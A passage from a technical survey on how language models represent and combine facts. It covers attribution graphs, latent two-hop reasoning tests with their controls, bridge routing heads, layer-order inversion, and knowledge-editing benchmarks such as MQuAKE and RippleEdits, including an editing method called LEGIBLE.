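F_{ab} = \sum_i \sum_k g_{ia}\, R_{ak}\, t_{ik}\, W_{bk}\, g_{ib}.
$$

Here $g_{ia}$ is 1 if feature $a$ is active at token $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $g_{ib}$ is defined the same way for feature $b$. The activity of unit $k$ at token $i$ is $t_{ik}$. $R_{ak}$ measures how well feature $a$ matches the pattern that the unit detects, and $W_{bk}$ measures how well the pattern that the unit adds matches feature $b$. Because the formula multiplies all five terms, an arrow appears only where both features and a unit that matches both are active at the same token. The formula sets negative values of $R$ and $W$ to zero, so the graph leaves out cases in which one feature suppresses another.

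Software then labels the edges. For a link in the first graph, it collects sentences where both features are active and sentences where only one is, then proposes a short phrase for the relation. Comparing the two sets helps when a feature is ambiguous. For example, "yellow" and "national park" occur together mostly because of Yellowstone, so a label about colour would be wrong. For an arrow between layers, the software uses the sentences where the arrow's weight is greatest, and the label has to describe how the first concept leads to the second.

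### What the textbook test supports

Winnicki and colleagues tested whether the first graph recovers the organisation of the biology book. They counted features as present in sentences, paragraphs, subchapters or whole chapters, and built a graph for each:

| Unit of text | Share of link strength within one chapter | Distance within chapters ÷ distance between chapters |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 87.0% | 0.83 |
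| Paragraph | 81.1% | 0.78 |
| Subchapter | 57.5% | 0.85 |
| Chapter | 23.0% | 0.98 |

In the sentence and paragraph graphs, most of the total link strength is between features from the same chapter, and these features also lie closer together than features from different chapters do. Winnicki and colleagues see this as evidence of a usable map of how the model organises biology internally, noting that the layout algorithm had no access to the chapter labels.

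However, the filter did have access to them, and it favoured features that were active mainly in particular parts of the book, which makes the graph more likely to separate the chapters. The pattern could also come from the book itself. A chapter on breathing mentions lungs and oxygen in the same sentences, so a graph of words that share a sentence, made without any language model, would probably recover many of the chapters too. To show that the structure comes from the model, researchers would have to compare the graph with one made from words and with one made from a network with random weights.

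The evidence for the arrows and edge labels consists of worked examples. Winnicki and colleagues say that an arrow is not "a literal claim of unique causal structure".

A reference graph could provide an independent check on the nodes. d'Aquin and Klochko (2025), in *Using Knowledge Graphs to Measure and Characterize the Interpretability of Deep Learning Interpretations*, tried this on a small text classifier that reads biographies of painters. For each internal unit, they took the 20 painters whose biographies activated it most and the 20 whose biographies activated it least, and looked up their properties in DBpedia. They trained a decision tree with at most three levels of yes-or-no questions to tell the two groups apart. One unit mainly responded to socialist realists, and its tree was right 92.5% of the time. A short tree can fit 40 painters partly by chance when it has many properties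 to choose from, so these trees need testing on other painters.

### Attribution graphs and the Dallas example

An attribution graph covers one prompt and one output token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method, which they developed at Anthropic. They train a large transcoder to imitate the model's feed-forward layers, with features that can contribute to every later layer. The imitation is imperfect, so they add "error nodes" that make up the difference on the prompt they are studying. They also hold the attention pattern fixed, meaning how much each token draws on each earlier one. Under these conditions, the effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

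$$
A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},
$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of the source feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is the amount that each unit of this activity adds to the input of the target feature. The researchers then remove nodes and edges that contribute little to the output, and group related features by hand.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". A knowledge graph would represent this as a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, with Texas as the bridge entity. In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming features together lead to "Austin". The researchers also found signs of a shortcut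 that doesn't depend on working out the state.

All this describes the imitation, so the researchers tested the explanation by changing features in Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those that promote a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features that promote a capital made the model answer with something else. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from an otherwise identical prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the answer depended on a representation of the state, at least for this prompt.

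Lindsey and colleagues chose their examples from cases where the method worked, and estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In broader tests, the estimated influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. The imitation responded much like the original model one layer after a change, but the differences grew over later layers.

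Holding attention fixed also hides part of the computation. When Claude chose "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to the letter B in the question, but did not show why Claude chose that option. A later post in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread extends the graphs to cover attention.

*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) reports that correct answers tend to have deeper and better connected attribution graphs than unfaithful answers do, and that this difference can help detect the unfaithful ones.

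### One edge, several meanings

An edge between Dallas and Texas could appear in any of these graphs, but it would need a different test in each:

| Graph | Meaning of the edge | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Decoded facts (Bronzini and colleagues) | The second run stated that Dallas is in Texas | Give the second run only the word "Dallas" and see whether the fact still appears |
| Features that occur together (Winnicki and colleagues) | Both features are often active in the same sentences | Repeat the count on other texts and compare it with a count of words |
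| Arrows between layers (Winnicki and colleagues) | On this sentence, the transcoder offers a route from one feature to the other | Suppress the Dallas feature at layer 20 and measure the Texas feature at layer 21 |
| Attribution graph (Lindsey and colleagues) | The Dallas features strengthened the Texas features on the way to this output | Suppress or replace features in the original model and check the answer |

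Only the decoded facts are triples. In the co-occurrence graph, Dallas could have an equally strong link to Houston, which is neither its state nor its capital. Attribution graphs show the direction and strength of an influence but not the relation, so the researcher must interpret the arrow from Dallas to Texas as "is in the state of".

Asking the model about something unrelated to the state, such as which American football team plays in Dallas, could test that interpretation. If the Texas features become just as active, the arrow may reflect a general association with the city rather than a step that the model takes to answer the question about the capital. The swap with California would still show that the model uses those features once they are active. Determining whether it does so for most questions of this form would require systematic tests with many two-hop questions.

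## Testing whether a model combines facts without writing the steps

Claude's answer about the capital of the state containing Dallas depended on its features for Texas, but that experiment covered a single prompt. With a knowledge graph, researchers can test thousands of questions, because any two linked triples make a two-hop question. The question names the first entity and both relations but leaves out the bridge entity, which the two triples share. The model has to answer immediately, so it can't write down the bridge entity first.

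A model may answer wrongly because it doesn't know one of the facts, or because it knows both and fails to combine them. Researchers therefore ask about each fact separately as well. In tests by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, GPT-J got 860 two-hop questions wrong, and for 562 of them it also got at least one of the single facts wrong. Those 562 failures are no evidence that it can't combine facts. Among the questions for which it knew both facts, its success rate was

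$$\frac{\text{all three questions correct}}{\text{both single-fact questions correct}} = \frac{233}{233 + 298} \approx 44\%.$$

### One question and its controls

Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Bridge Routing Heads*, add two more control questions. Their dataset contains 82,020 pairs of linked triples from Wikidata, such as (Stephen Harper, country of citizenship, Canada) and (Canada, capital, Ottawa). Each pair produces five questions:

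| Question | Purpose | Answer required to keep the pair |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of the country of citizenship of Stephen Harper? | The two-hop test | None, since this is the test |
| What is the country of citizenship of Stephen Harper? | Checks the first fact | Canada |
| What is the capital of Canada? | Checks the second fact | Ottawa |
| What is the capital of the country of citizenship of? | Checks for a guess based on the relations alone | Anything except Ottawa |
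| What is the capital of Stephen Harper? | Checks for a direct link from Harper to Ottawa | Anything except Ottawa |

In English, 10,059 of the pairs passed all four checks for Llama 3.1 70B. The model answered 3,538 of those two-hop questions correctly, or 35%. The much smaller Llama 3 8B scored 59% in Liu and colleagues' tests, which checked the single facts but didn't filter out the last two kinds of guess. The questions also differed, so the filtering may explain only part of the gap.

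The last control question is imperfect. A model might treat "the capital of Stephen Harper" as the capital of his country and reach Ottawa through Canada, so the filter would discard a question that the model answers by combining facts. Another model might pass the check because the odd wording keeps it from answering "Ottawa", yet still rely on a direct link when it gets the full question.

### Shortcuts

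Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a direct association between the first entity and the answer, like the one between Marie Curie and Poland. Many texts mention both Harper and Ottawa because he worked there for nine years as prime minister.

Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, use Wikidata to remove such cases. They build chains of one to six triples and reject any chain in which Wikidata directly links two entities that aren't neighbours, or in which an earlier entity's name contains a later one's. This filter is easy to apply, but it can miss entities that texts often mention together if Wikidata doesn't link them.

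A stricter filter uses text instead of the graph. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues removed questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in a model's training text. One of their examples is the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States, which a model could also guess because Johansson is American. Companies seldom publish their training text, so this kind of filter can only estimate what a model was trained on.

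After this filtering, the best models combined the two facts 80% of the time when the bridge entity was a country, but only 5% when it was a year. Overall accuracy therefore depends heavily on the mix of relations in the test.

A model that answers the two-hop question correctly but gets one of the single facts wrong may not have taken a shortcut, although some researchers also suspect one in this case. Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, gave a Google model two documents that contained the necessary facts. For up to 33% of the two-hop questions it answered correctly, the model failed the separate question about the bridge entity. But the document about the bridge entity contributed substantially to the correct answer's probability, so the model hadn't simply bypassed it.

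### Facts from memory and facts in the prompt

Detkov and colleagues tested 15 open models with their reasoning mode turned off, using only chains of facts in which the model knew each individual fact. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models answered 37% to 64% of the two-hop questions correctly. With four or more hops, they got at most 12% right.

The same models did far better when the prompt contained the facts. The researchers gave every entity an invented name so that the models couldn't use memory, and mixed in 16 other chains with the same relations. All three models correctly answered every two-hop question and at least 94% of the three-hop questions. The models can therefore follow two links, but they often fail when they have to retrieve both from their weights.

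On six-hop questions, the models scored 2% to 6% from memory alone and 4% to 29% from the prompt alone. They scored 36% to 71% when the prompt gave the facts under their real names, which let them use both sources. Memory evidently helped, although real names can also help a model guess which answers are plausible.

Models can also fail to follow links between facts stated in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on a prompt of seven short sentences: three birth years, three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and a question. Even models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did not reliably beat guessing.

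### Results for frontier models

Greenblatt (2026) made shortcuts unlikely by using numbers to connect unrelated facts in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*. One question was which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Few texts would connect Tesla with radon, and always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-fact questions correctly, so missing knowledge explains few of its failures.

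Greenblatt also tested the effect of adding filler tokens, the numbers from 1 to 300, after the question. They contain no useful information, but the model computes hidden states for each one before it answers.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4 with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with filler | 60% | 34% |

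The figures for GPT-4 come from whichever prompt gave the highest score. Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. Scores also depended on which facts were tested. On a set of better-known facts, Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53%.

Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off, so Greenblatt wrote the beginning of its reply and counted any response that came with reasoning as wrong. The service could have failed to report some hidden reasoning, but Greenblatt puts the chance that this greatly inflated the scores at a bit less than 10%.

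OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went further in an informal test by Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*. Subramani wrote 24 new prompts and ran each at least 20 times on Astra and on an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The service reported no reasoning tokens in any run. Four of the prompts ask for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. An airport bears the inventor's name, and each prompt identifies the city that the airport serves in a more roundabout way:

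| Description of the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, on the longest river through Albert Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

The last step adds only the well-known fact that Einstein came from Ulm, yet Astra's accuracy fell from 62% to 20%. This suggests that the length of the chain itself lowers accuracy, not just the obscurity of the facts. But Subramani picked these few prompts as especially instructive, and percentages based on 20 or 50 runs of one question don't show how Astra would do on other chains of the same length.

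*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports that Astra also scored 100% on n-hop lookup, a benchmark with chains of up to ten hops, while GPT-5.5 scored 63%. The benchmark is part of a suite from Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which uses prompts and output format restrictions to stop models from writing steps. A lookup task may supply its facts in the prompt, so this score isn't evidence that Astra can combine ten facts from memory.

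High accuracy on questions without obvious shortcuts is good evidence that a model combines facts somehow, but it doesn't show whether the model retrieves the bridge entity first, or at all. To find out, researchers need access to the hidden states, so they work with open models, which are mostly smaller and older than those in these tables.

### The logit lens and the first evidence

The simplest way to look for a bridge entity is the logit lens, introduced in 2020 by a blogger known as nostalgebraist, which applies the model's final step to hidden states from earlier layers. For the question about Harper's country, a researcher can use the hidden state at "Harper" to compute the probability of "Canada" at each layer. If that probability rises in the middle layers, although the prompt never mentions Canada, the model has probably retrieved the bridge entity. The logit lens works best near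 the end of the network, where hidden states already have the form that the final step is designed for. It also gives probabilities only for single tokens, so researchers usually track just the first token of a long name.

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested each hop separately. One of their prompts was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. For the first hop, they checked whether naming this song, instead of one by another singer, made Wonder more prominent in the hidden states. For the second hop, they altered the hidden states to make Wonder even more prominent, and checked whether the model's answer moved closer to the one it gives when asked directly about Wonder's mother.

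The evidence was substantial for the first hop but only moderate for the second. For some combinations of relations, over 80% of the prompts showed signs of both hops. Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second.

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) identified a possible reason for these failures. They decoded hidden states into text with Patchscopes and found that models identify the bridge entity in early layers and begin the second hop much later. If the computation has already passed the layers that hold the second fact by then, the model can't use it. To test this, they copied a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one, so that it went through the intervening layers again. This "back-patching" corrected many wrong answers.

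It does not prove that timing caused the errors, however. Researchers who try many pairs of layers have many chances to hit on the correct answer. Liu and colleagues also propose a different explanation, that the inserted state helps by making the final answer itself easier to recall.

### Why the second hop can fail

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined the timing problem in a model whose training the researchers fully controlled. They trained a small eight-layer network on invented facts about entities that were just symbols, so it couldn't learn shortcuts from ordinary text.

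The network learned every single fact. It also practised two-hop questions, but these used only one group of the facts. The researchers then tested new combinations:

| First fact practised in two-hop questions? | Second fact practised in two-hop questions? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Eventually perfect |
| No | Yes | Partial improvement, later in training |
| Yes | No | Near chance |
| No | No | Near chance |

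The network could use an unpractised fact as the first hop but not as the second. With the logit lens, Zhang and colleagues found that the bridge entity was prominent by layer 5 and that the answer's probability rose in later layers. Biran and colleagues described the same order.

To check whether the network used the bridge entity, they then replaced the entity's hidden state at layer 5 with one from a different fact about the same entity. In the earlier example, this is like replacing the "Canada" retrieved for Harper with the "Canada" retrieved for another Canadian. Early in training the answer usually changed, but later it usually stayed correct, and accuracy on new combinations rose at about the same time. Inserting random noise instead lowered accuracy. The network therefore needs the bridge entity, and it combines facts well only once it represents that entity in much the same way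 regardless of which fact led to it.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to what the upper layers learn. When the network answers "What is the capital of Canada?", its lower layers retrieve Ottawa and the upper layers only have to output it. In a two-hop question, Canada doesn't appear until layer 5, so the upper layers would have to retrieve Ottawa themselves. They learn to do this only for facts that appeared as second hops in training.

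Based on this diagnosis, the researchers made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four and ran the hidden states through the network a second time. The layers that store the single facts could then process the bridge entity too, and the network succeeded on all four kinds of combination.

The result might help to explain GPT-6 Astra's performance. Press reports describe Astra as a looped model, which reuses its layers in a similar way, and Subramani thinks this reuse gives Astra several chances to retrieve stored facts. Subramani says OpenAI instead attributes the improvement to greater intelligence. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka points out that a larger ordinary model would also do more computation before each token, and that the press may have misunderstood the design. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without access to the model.

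The small network is also an imperfect guide to large models, which learn facts from varied texts rather than from isolated triples. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that models failed to combine two facts that researchers had added to them, but could combine one added fact with one they already knew.

### Bridge routing heads

Kim and colleagues looked for the parts of large models that carry the bridge entity to the place where the model produces its answer. They studied Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. Each model has 5,120 attention heads. For each head $h$, they estimated its importance $I$ for three kinds of question and combined the results:

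$$\operatorname{score}(h) = z(I_{\text{first fact}}) + z(I_{\text{two-hop}}) - z(I_{\text{second fact}}).$$

The function $z$ puts the three estimates on a common scale. A head scores highly if it matters when the model has to work out the bridge entity, but not when the question already names it. The researchers took the heads that scored highly in all five languages and kept those whose removal made correct answers less likely. This left 70 "bridge routing heads" in Llama and 42 in Qwen. Other heads, mostly specific to one language, had smaller effects in each model.

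The researchers tested the heads together by replacing each head's output with its average over many questions. For Korean questions, this lowered the typical probability that Llama gave the correct answer from about 49% to 6%. Doing the same to an equal number of random heads in the same layers lowered it only to about 46%.

They also doubled the heads' output on questions that a model had answered correctly in English but wrongly in another language. This corrected 37% to 52% of Llama's errors, depending on the language, and 12% to 35% of Qwen's. Doubling the output of random heads corrected about 10% of Llama's errors and 5% of Qwen's on average. The change also made Llama get about a tenth of its previously correct answers wrong.

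These interventions are strong evidence that the heads affect two-hop answers, but the evidence that the heads carry the bridge entity is weaker. Kim and colleagues chose the heads largely for their importance to two-hop questions and tested removing the whole group only on those questions, so the heads might also matter for simpler ones. They used Patchscopes to check for the bridge entity only in the language-specific groups, where a head needed just one success in several attempts to qualify. When they required at least three successes, Llama's Korean group shrank from eight heads to one, and its Chinese and Spanish groups disappeared.

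### Whether the hops happen in order

The name "bridge routing heads" assumes that a model finds Canada first and Ottawa afterwards. Liu and colleagues challenge this assumption. They used questions with two to four hops from a dataset called MQuAKE and kept those for which GPT-J or Llama 3 8B answered both the full question and every single fact correctly. With Patchscopes, they then recorded the earliest layer at which the first bridge entity appeared at the last token of the subject's name, and the earliest layer at which the answer appeared at the last token of the question. The averages were:

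| Hops | GPT-J: first bridge entity | GPT-J: answer | Llama 3 8B: first bridge entity | Llama 3 8B: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 | 8.4 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.4 | 9.5 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

On average, two-hop questions fit the expected order in both models, but for four-hop questions in Llama, the answer appeared before the first bridge entity. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion and report that two-hop questions don't show it, which is true only of the averages. Among the individual Llama questions for which Patchscopes could decode both entities, the answer came first in 37% of two-hop questions, 46% of three-hop questions and 70% of four-hop questions.

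Liu and colleagues conclude that models don't work through the hops strictly in order. In their account, the words of the question can make the final answer available early, while the model also retrieves the bridge entities. Later attention layers then select the answer.

The decoding method may partly explain the early appearances. Liu and colleagues note that decoding early layers can produce random text containing common names, such as countries and cities, some of which will match the answer by chance. Filtering out most of the doubtful outputs did not remove the four-hop inversion in Llama, but one filter narrowed the gap to 5.9 versus 5.8 layers.

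Even if the answer does appear early, the model may not use it, so the researchers damaged hidden states to find out which ones affected the final answer. In GPT-J, damage to early layers at the end of the question had more effect than damage at the subject, especially on longer chains. In Llama, damage at the end of the question had much less effect than damage at the subject. These results don't match the table well, because the answer appeared before the first bridge entity on average in Llama, not GPT-J, yet GPT-J's answers depended more on the early states at the end of the question.

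The disagreement with Zhang and colleagues is therefore smaller than it looks. Their network had no direct associations to use, so it had to find the bridge entity first. A model trained on ordinary text may have learned both to use direct associations and to go through the bridge entity. Kim and colleagues' interventions don't settle the order of the steps either, because removing an attention head shows that it matters but not what the model had retrieved before using it.

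A more direct test would start with questions for which "Ottawa" becomes decodable before "Canada". Once "Canada" appears, researchers could replace its representation with that of France. If the model then answered "Paris", it would still be relying on the bridge entity, even though "Ottawa" was decodable first. If it kept answering "Ottawa", it might be using a shortcut, or the swap might have come too late to change the answer. Researchers would have to repeat the swap at other layers to rule out the second explanation.

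## Testing changed and erased facts through linked facts

Replacing a hidden state affects a single run of a model. Researchers can also change the weights, which changes the model's answer in every run, and use a knowledge graph to find which other answers should change. If the model has incorporated the new fact, its answers about facts that depend on it should change too, while its answers about unrelated facts should stay the same.

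### One change and its consequences

Suppose a model has learned that Lena Hart, an invented person, is French. A researcher then edits the triple (Lena Hart, country of citizenship, France) so that it ends in Japan. The graph supplies the answers that the edited model should give:

| Question | Answer before | Required answer after |
|---|---|---|
| Which country is Lena Hart a citizen of? | France | Japan |
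| Who is the head of state of the country Lena Hart is a citizen of? | The president of France | The emperor of Japan |
| Who is the head of state of Japan? | The emperor of Japan | The emperor of Japan |
| Where was Lena Hart born? | Lyon | Lyon |
| Which country was the actor Jean Marais a citizen of? | France | France |

The first question only tests whether the edit worked. The second is a two-hop question with Japan as its new bridge entity. The model already knows Japan's head of state, but nobody has trained it to connect that person with Lena Hart. The last three questions test for damage. A model that answers "Japan" to every question about citizenship would get the first question right but the last one wrong.

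### CounterFact, MQuAKE and RippleEdits

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to test edits made with ROME and similar methods. It has 21,919 records adapted from ParaRel and Wikidata, according to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024). Each record replaces a true object with a false one, and includes two paraphrases of the edited statement and ten prompts about similar subjects. If an edit places the Louvre in Rome, for example, the model should still place other Paris landmarks in Paris. The paraphrases detect edits that work for only one wording, and the other prompts detect edits that also change facts about similar subjects, but neither set tests the consequences of the new fact.

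Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, test consequences with chains of linked triples:

1. Sample a chain of two to four triples from Wikidata, using 37 common relations and well-known entities.
2. Discard the chain if GPT-J can't recall every fact in it.
3. Have ChatGPT write three questions that name only the first entity and ask for the last.
4. Replace one or more objects with false ones of the same kind, and follow the new chain to find the new answer.

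In one example, an edit changes the creator of the film character WALL-E to James Watt, who worked for the University of Glasgow. A second edit moves the university to Beijing. The city where the creator's employer has its headquarters therefore changes from Emeryville, where Pixar is based, to Beijing.

Before any edits, GPT-J answered at least one of the three questions correctly for 40.5% of the chains. After editing with ROME, it recalled 88.3% of the new facts but succeeded on only 7.4% of the chains. Letting it write out its steps raised this to 19.9%.

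RippleEdits, introduced by Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, covers more kinds of consequence. The researchers wrote logical rules and question templates for 54 Wikidata relations, which produce six kinds of test. One of their examples gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe:

| Test | Example | Should the answer change? |
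|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | The siblings of Nicholas Carminowe | Yes |
| Facts about the new object | The professions of Prince's siblings | Yes |
| Facts that lead to the subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | Yes |
| Other names for the subject | The siblings of Prince Roger Nelson | Yes |
| Other correct objects | Whether Tyka Nelson is Prince's sibling | No |
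| Other relations | Prince's mother | No |

Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits and test questions whose required answers the model could already give. Even so, three editing methods averaged between 38% and 66% accuracy. Edits nearly always carried over to other names for the subject, but models had more trouble with logical consequences, especially for popular entities. With ROME, GPT-J correctly answered 53.8% of questions about logical consequences for randomly chosen facts, but only 5.5% for facts about popular subjects, which have more related facts to update.

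Stating the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better than changing the weights. It scored 29 points higher than ROME on a Llama model, so the model could work out many of the consequences when the prompt included the new fact. In samples of ROME's failures, the model kept the old answer only 20% to 27% of the time. Otherwise it gave a different wrong answer, produced unrelated text or avoided the question.

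Some required answers are debatable, because a single changed triple doesn't fully describe a changed world. If Lena Hart becomes Japanese, she may or may not have moved to Japan. Tests about her country's head of state avoid this problem, since the answer follows from the two triples.

### The two-hop curse

Models also fail on such questions after ordinary training, so crude editing methods may not be the only cause. In *The Two-Hop Curse*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned, or further trained, four existing models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. Facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing" appeared in separate documents, with 30 wordings of each. The models also practised two-hop questions about 450 couples before being tested on 243 others.

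The models learned the single facts and did well on the two-hop questions when they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, their accuracy was no better than chance. In the two models whose probabilities the researchers could check, the correct city was no more probable than a random one from the test. Balesni and colleagues named this complete failure the two-hop curse and concluded that language models lack a general ability to combine facts internally.

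The revised version, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, withdraws that conclusion. In its new experiment, researchers taught Llama 3 8B invented facts linking fictional people to real things, such as a person's favourite programming language, then asked who created that language. The model recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the original ones, such as the language's creator, and answered about 20% of the two-hop questions. That is well above chance but far below the score it would get if it always combined the facts it knew. Changing Lena Hart's citizenship also leads to questions that require a new fact followed by an original one.

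### Missing skill or unusable form

One explanation is that models haven't had enough training in combining facts. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained small models from scratch and found that they could learn to combine two, three or four facts without writing out the steps. However, the amount of training data they needed grew exponentially with the number of facts to combine. If models lack this training, the remedy is to add reasoning exercises to the training text. An editing method called CaKE does this for each new fact.

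The other explanation concerns the form in which a model learns the fact. A model trained on "Russ is married to Hay" learns to produce "Hay" as an output. To answer where Russ's spouse was born, it has to use Hay as an input for looking up the birthplace. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* proposes that a representation suited to the first task may not suit the second. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* similarly suggests, based on measurements of how much information models can store, that models must learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions without written steps.

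The timing problem that Biran and colleagues described, in which the model stores the second fact in layers that come too early, is a simpler explanation, but it can't be the whole one. Balesni and colleagues trained the first facts into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the second facts into higher ones, and accuracy stayed near chance.

### Patching the bridge entity

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) gives the most direct evidence about the form of the new fact. It uses 213 MQuAKE questions that link a changed fact to an original one, in that order, as in the question about Lena Hart's head of state. Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 54% of the corresponding questions about its original facts. After it was fine-tuned on several wordings of each new fact, it could state nearly all the new facts but correctly answered only 30% of the 213 questions.

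The usual MQuAKE score does not show this drop. In 241 of the 300 two-hop cases that Shi used for that score, the answer is the newly trained object. Fine-tuned models answered 81% to 89% of such questions correctly because they only had to produce the word they had just learned.

A lack of skill at combining facts doesn't explain the drop well, since the same model combined its original facts much more often. Training with reasoning exercises didn't help either, with CaKE reaching 27%. Many of the wrong answers also fit the idea that the model had learned the new object only as something to output. The fine-tuned and CaKE-trained models gave the bridge entity itself in 25% to 56% of their errors, such as answering "Japan" when asked for a head of state.

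Shi then used patching to test whether the second hop still worked:

1. Give the original model the sentence "This is about Japan" and save its hidden state at "Japan".
2. Give the fine-tuned model the two-hop question.
3. At the end of the phrase that describes Lena Hart's country, replace the hidden state at one layer with the saved state from the same layer.

When the questions were phrased as unfinished sentences, this raised accuracy from 21–28%, depending on the training method, to about 54%. The unedited model scored 51% on its original facts in this format. Inserting the old country or an unrelated entity gave at most 20%, so the improvement didn't come from merely disturbing the hidden state. In a separate test on unedited models, the replacement worked in early and middle layers but not in late layers.

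This is strong evidence that the second hop was intact and that the fine-tuned model had failed to produce a usable representation of Japan. It doesn't show what was wrong with the representation, because the replacement does the whole first hop. Shi therefore compared hidden states directly. At layer 24 of 28, the state at the bridge phrase was closer to the new entity than to the old one in 23% of questions before the edit and in only 38% after fine-tuning.

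### Training the model to represent the new entity

Based on this diagnosis, Shi added two terms to the training objective and called the method LEGIBLE. For Lena Hart, the objective is

$$
L = L_{\text{text}} + 3\,(L_{\text{read}} + L_{\text{keep}}), \qquad
L_{\text{read}} = \frac{\|h_t(d) - e_t(\text{Japan})\|^2}{\|e_t(\text{Japan})\|^2}.
$$

$L_{\text{text}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting the sentences that state the new fact. In the second term, $L_{\text{read}}$, $d$ is a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart", and $h_t(d)$ is the hidden state at its last token in layer $t$. The target, $e_t(\text{Japan})$, is the original model's hidden state at "Japan" in "This is about Japan". Minimising $L_{\text{read}}$ therefore gives later layers a similar input for the phrase as for the country's name. $L_{\text{keep}}$ does the same for three other people, but with their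 own original states as targets, so that the model doesn't start treating them as Japanese citizens too.

Shi chose layer 24 for Qwen2.5-7B by blocking later tokens from attending to the bridge phrase, starting at different layers. When the block started at layer 24, at least 90% of the correct answers stayed correct, so the model had mostly finished using the phrase by then. The training included no two-hop questions.

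| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original facts, no edit | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| Fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| CaKE | 27% | 34% | 31% |
| AlphaEdit | 53% | 46% | 48% |
| LEGIBLE | 71% | 62% | 63% |

In a further experiment, Shi changed only the target, pulling the phrase towards either the numbers that make the model output "Japan" or those that represent the word "Japan" before the first layer. Accuracy was 22% to 27%, slightly worse than with plain fine-tuning. This supports the explanation that the form of the new fact matters, not just the presence of some information about Japan.

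AlphaEdit, an editing method related to ROME, writes the new fact into early layers at the subject's name. It never sets a target for the bridge phrase, yet its edited facts did nearly as well as the original ones. But when the edited fact was the second one, whose subject is the unnamed bridge entity, AlphaEdit's accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B fell to 9%, compared with 82% for LEGIBLE.

The rise to 71% doesn't necessarily mean that LEGIBLE's facts are better than the original ones, because the edited and original questions have different second facts. Japan's head of state may be easier to recall than the original country's. The scoring is also lenient, because it accepts a correct name anywhere in a short output. Stricter scoring gave the same ranking, with 50% for LEGIBLE, 35% for the original facts and 15% for fine-tuning. LEGIBLE also did more damage than AlphaEdit. Qwen2.5-7B retained 66% of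 its facts about other subjects of the same relation after LEGIBLE, compared with 98% after AlphaEdit.

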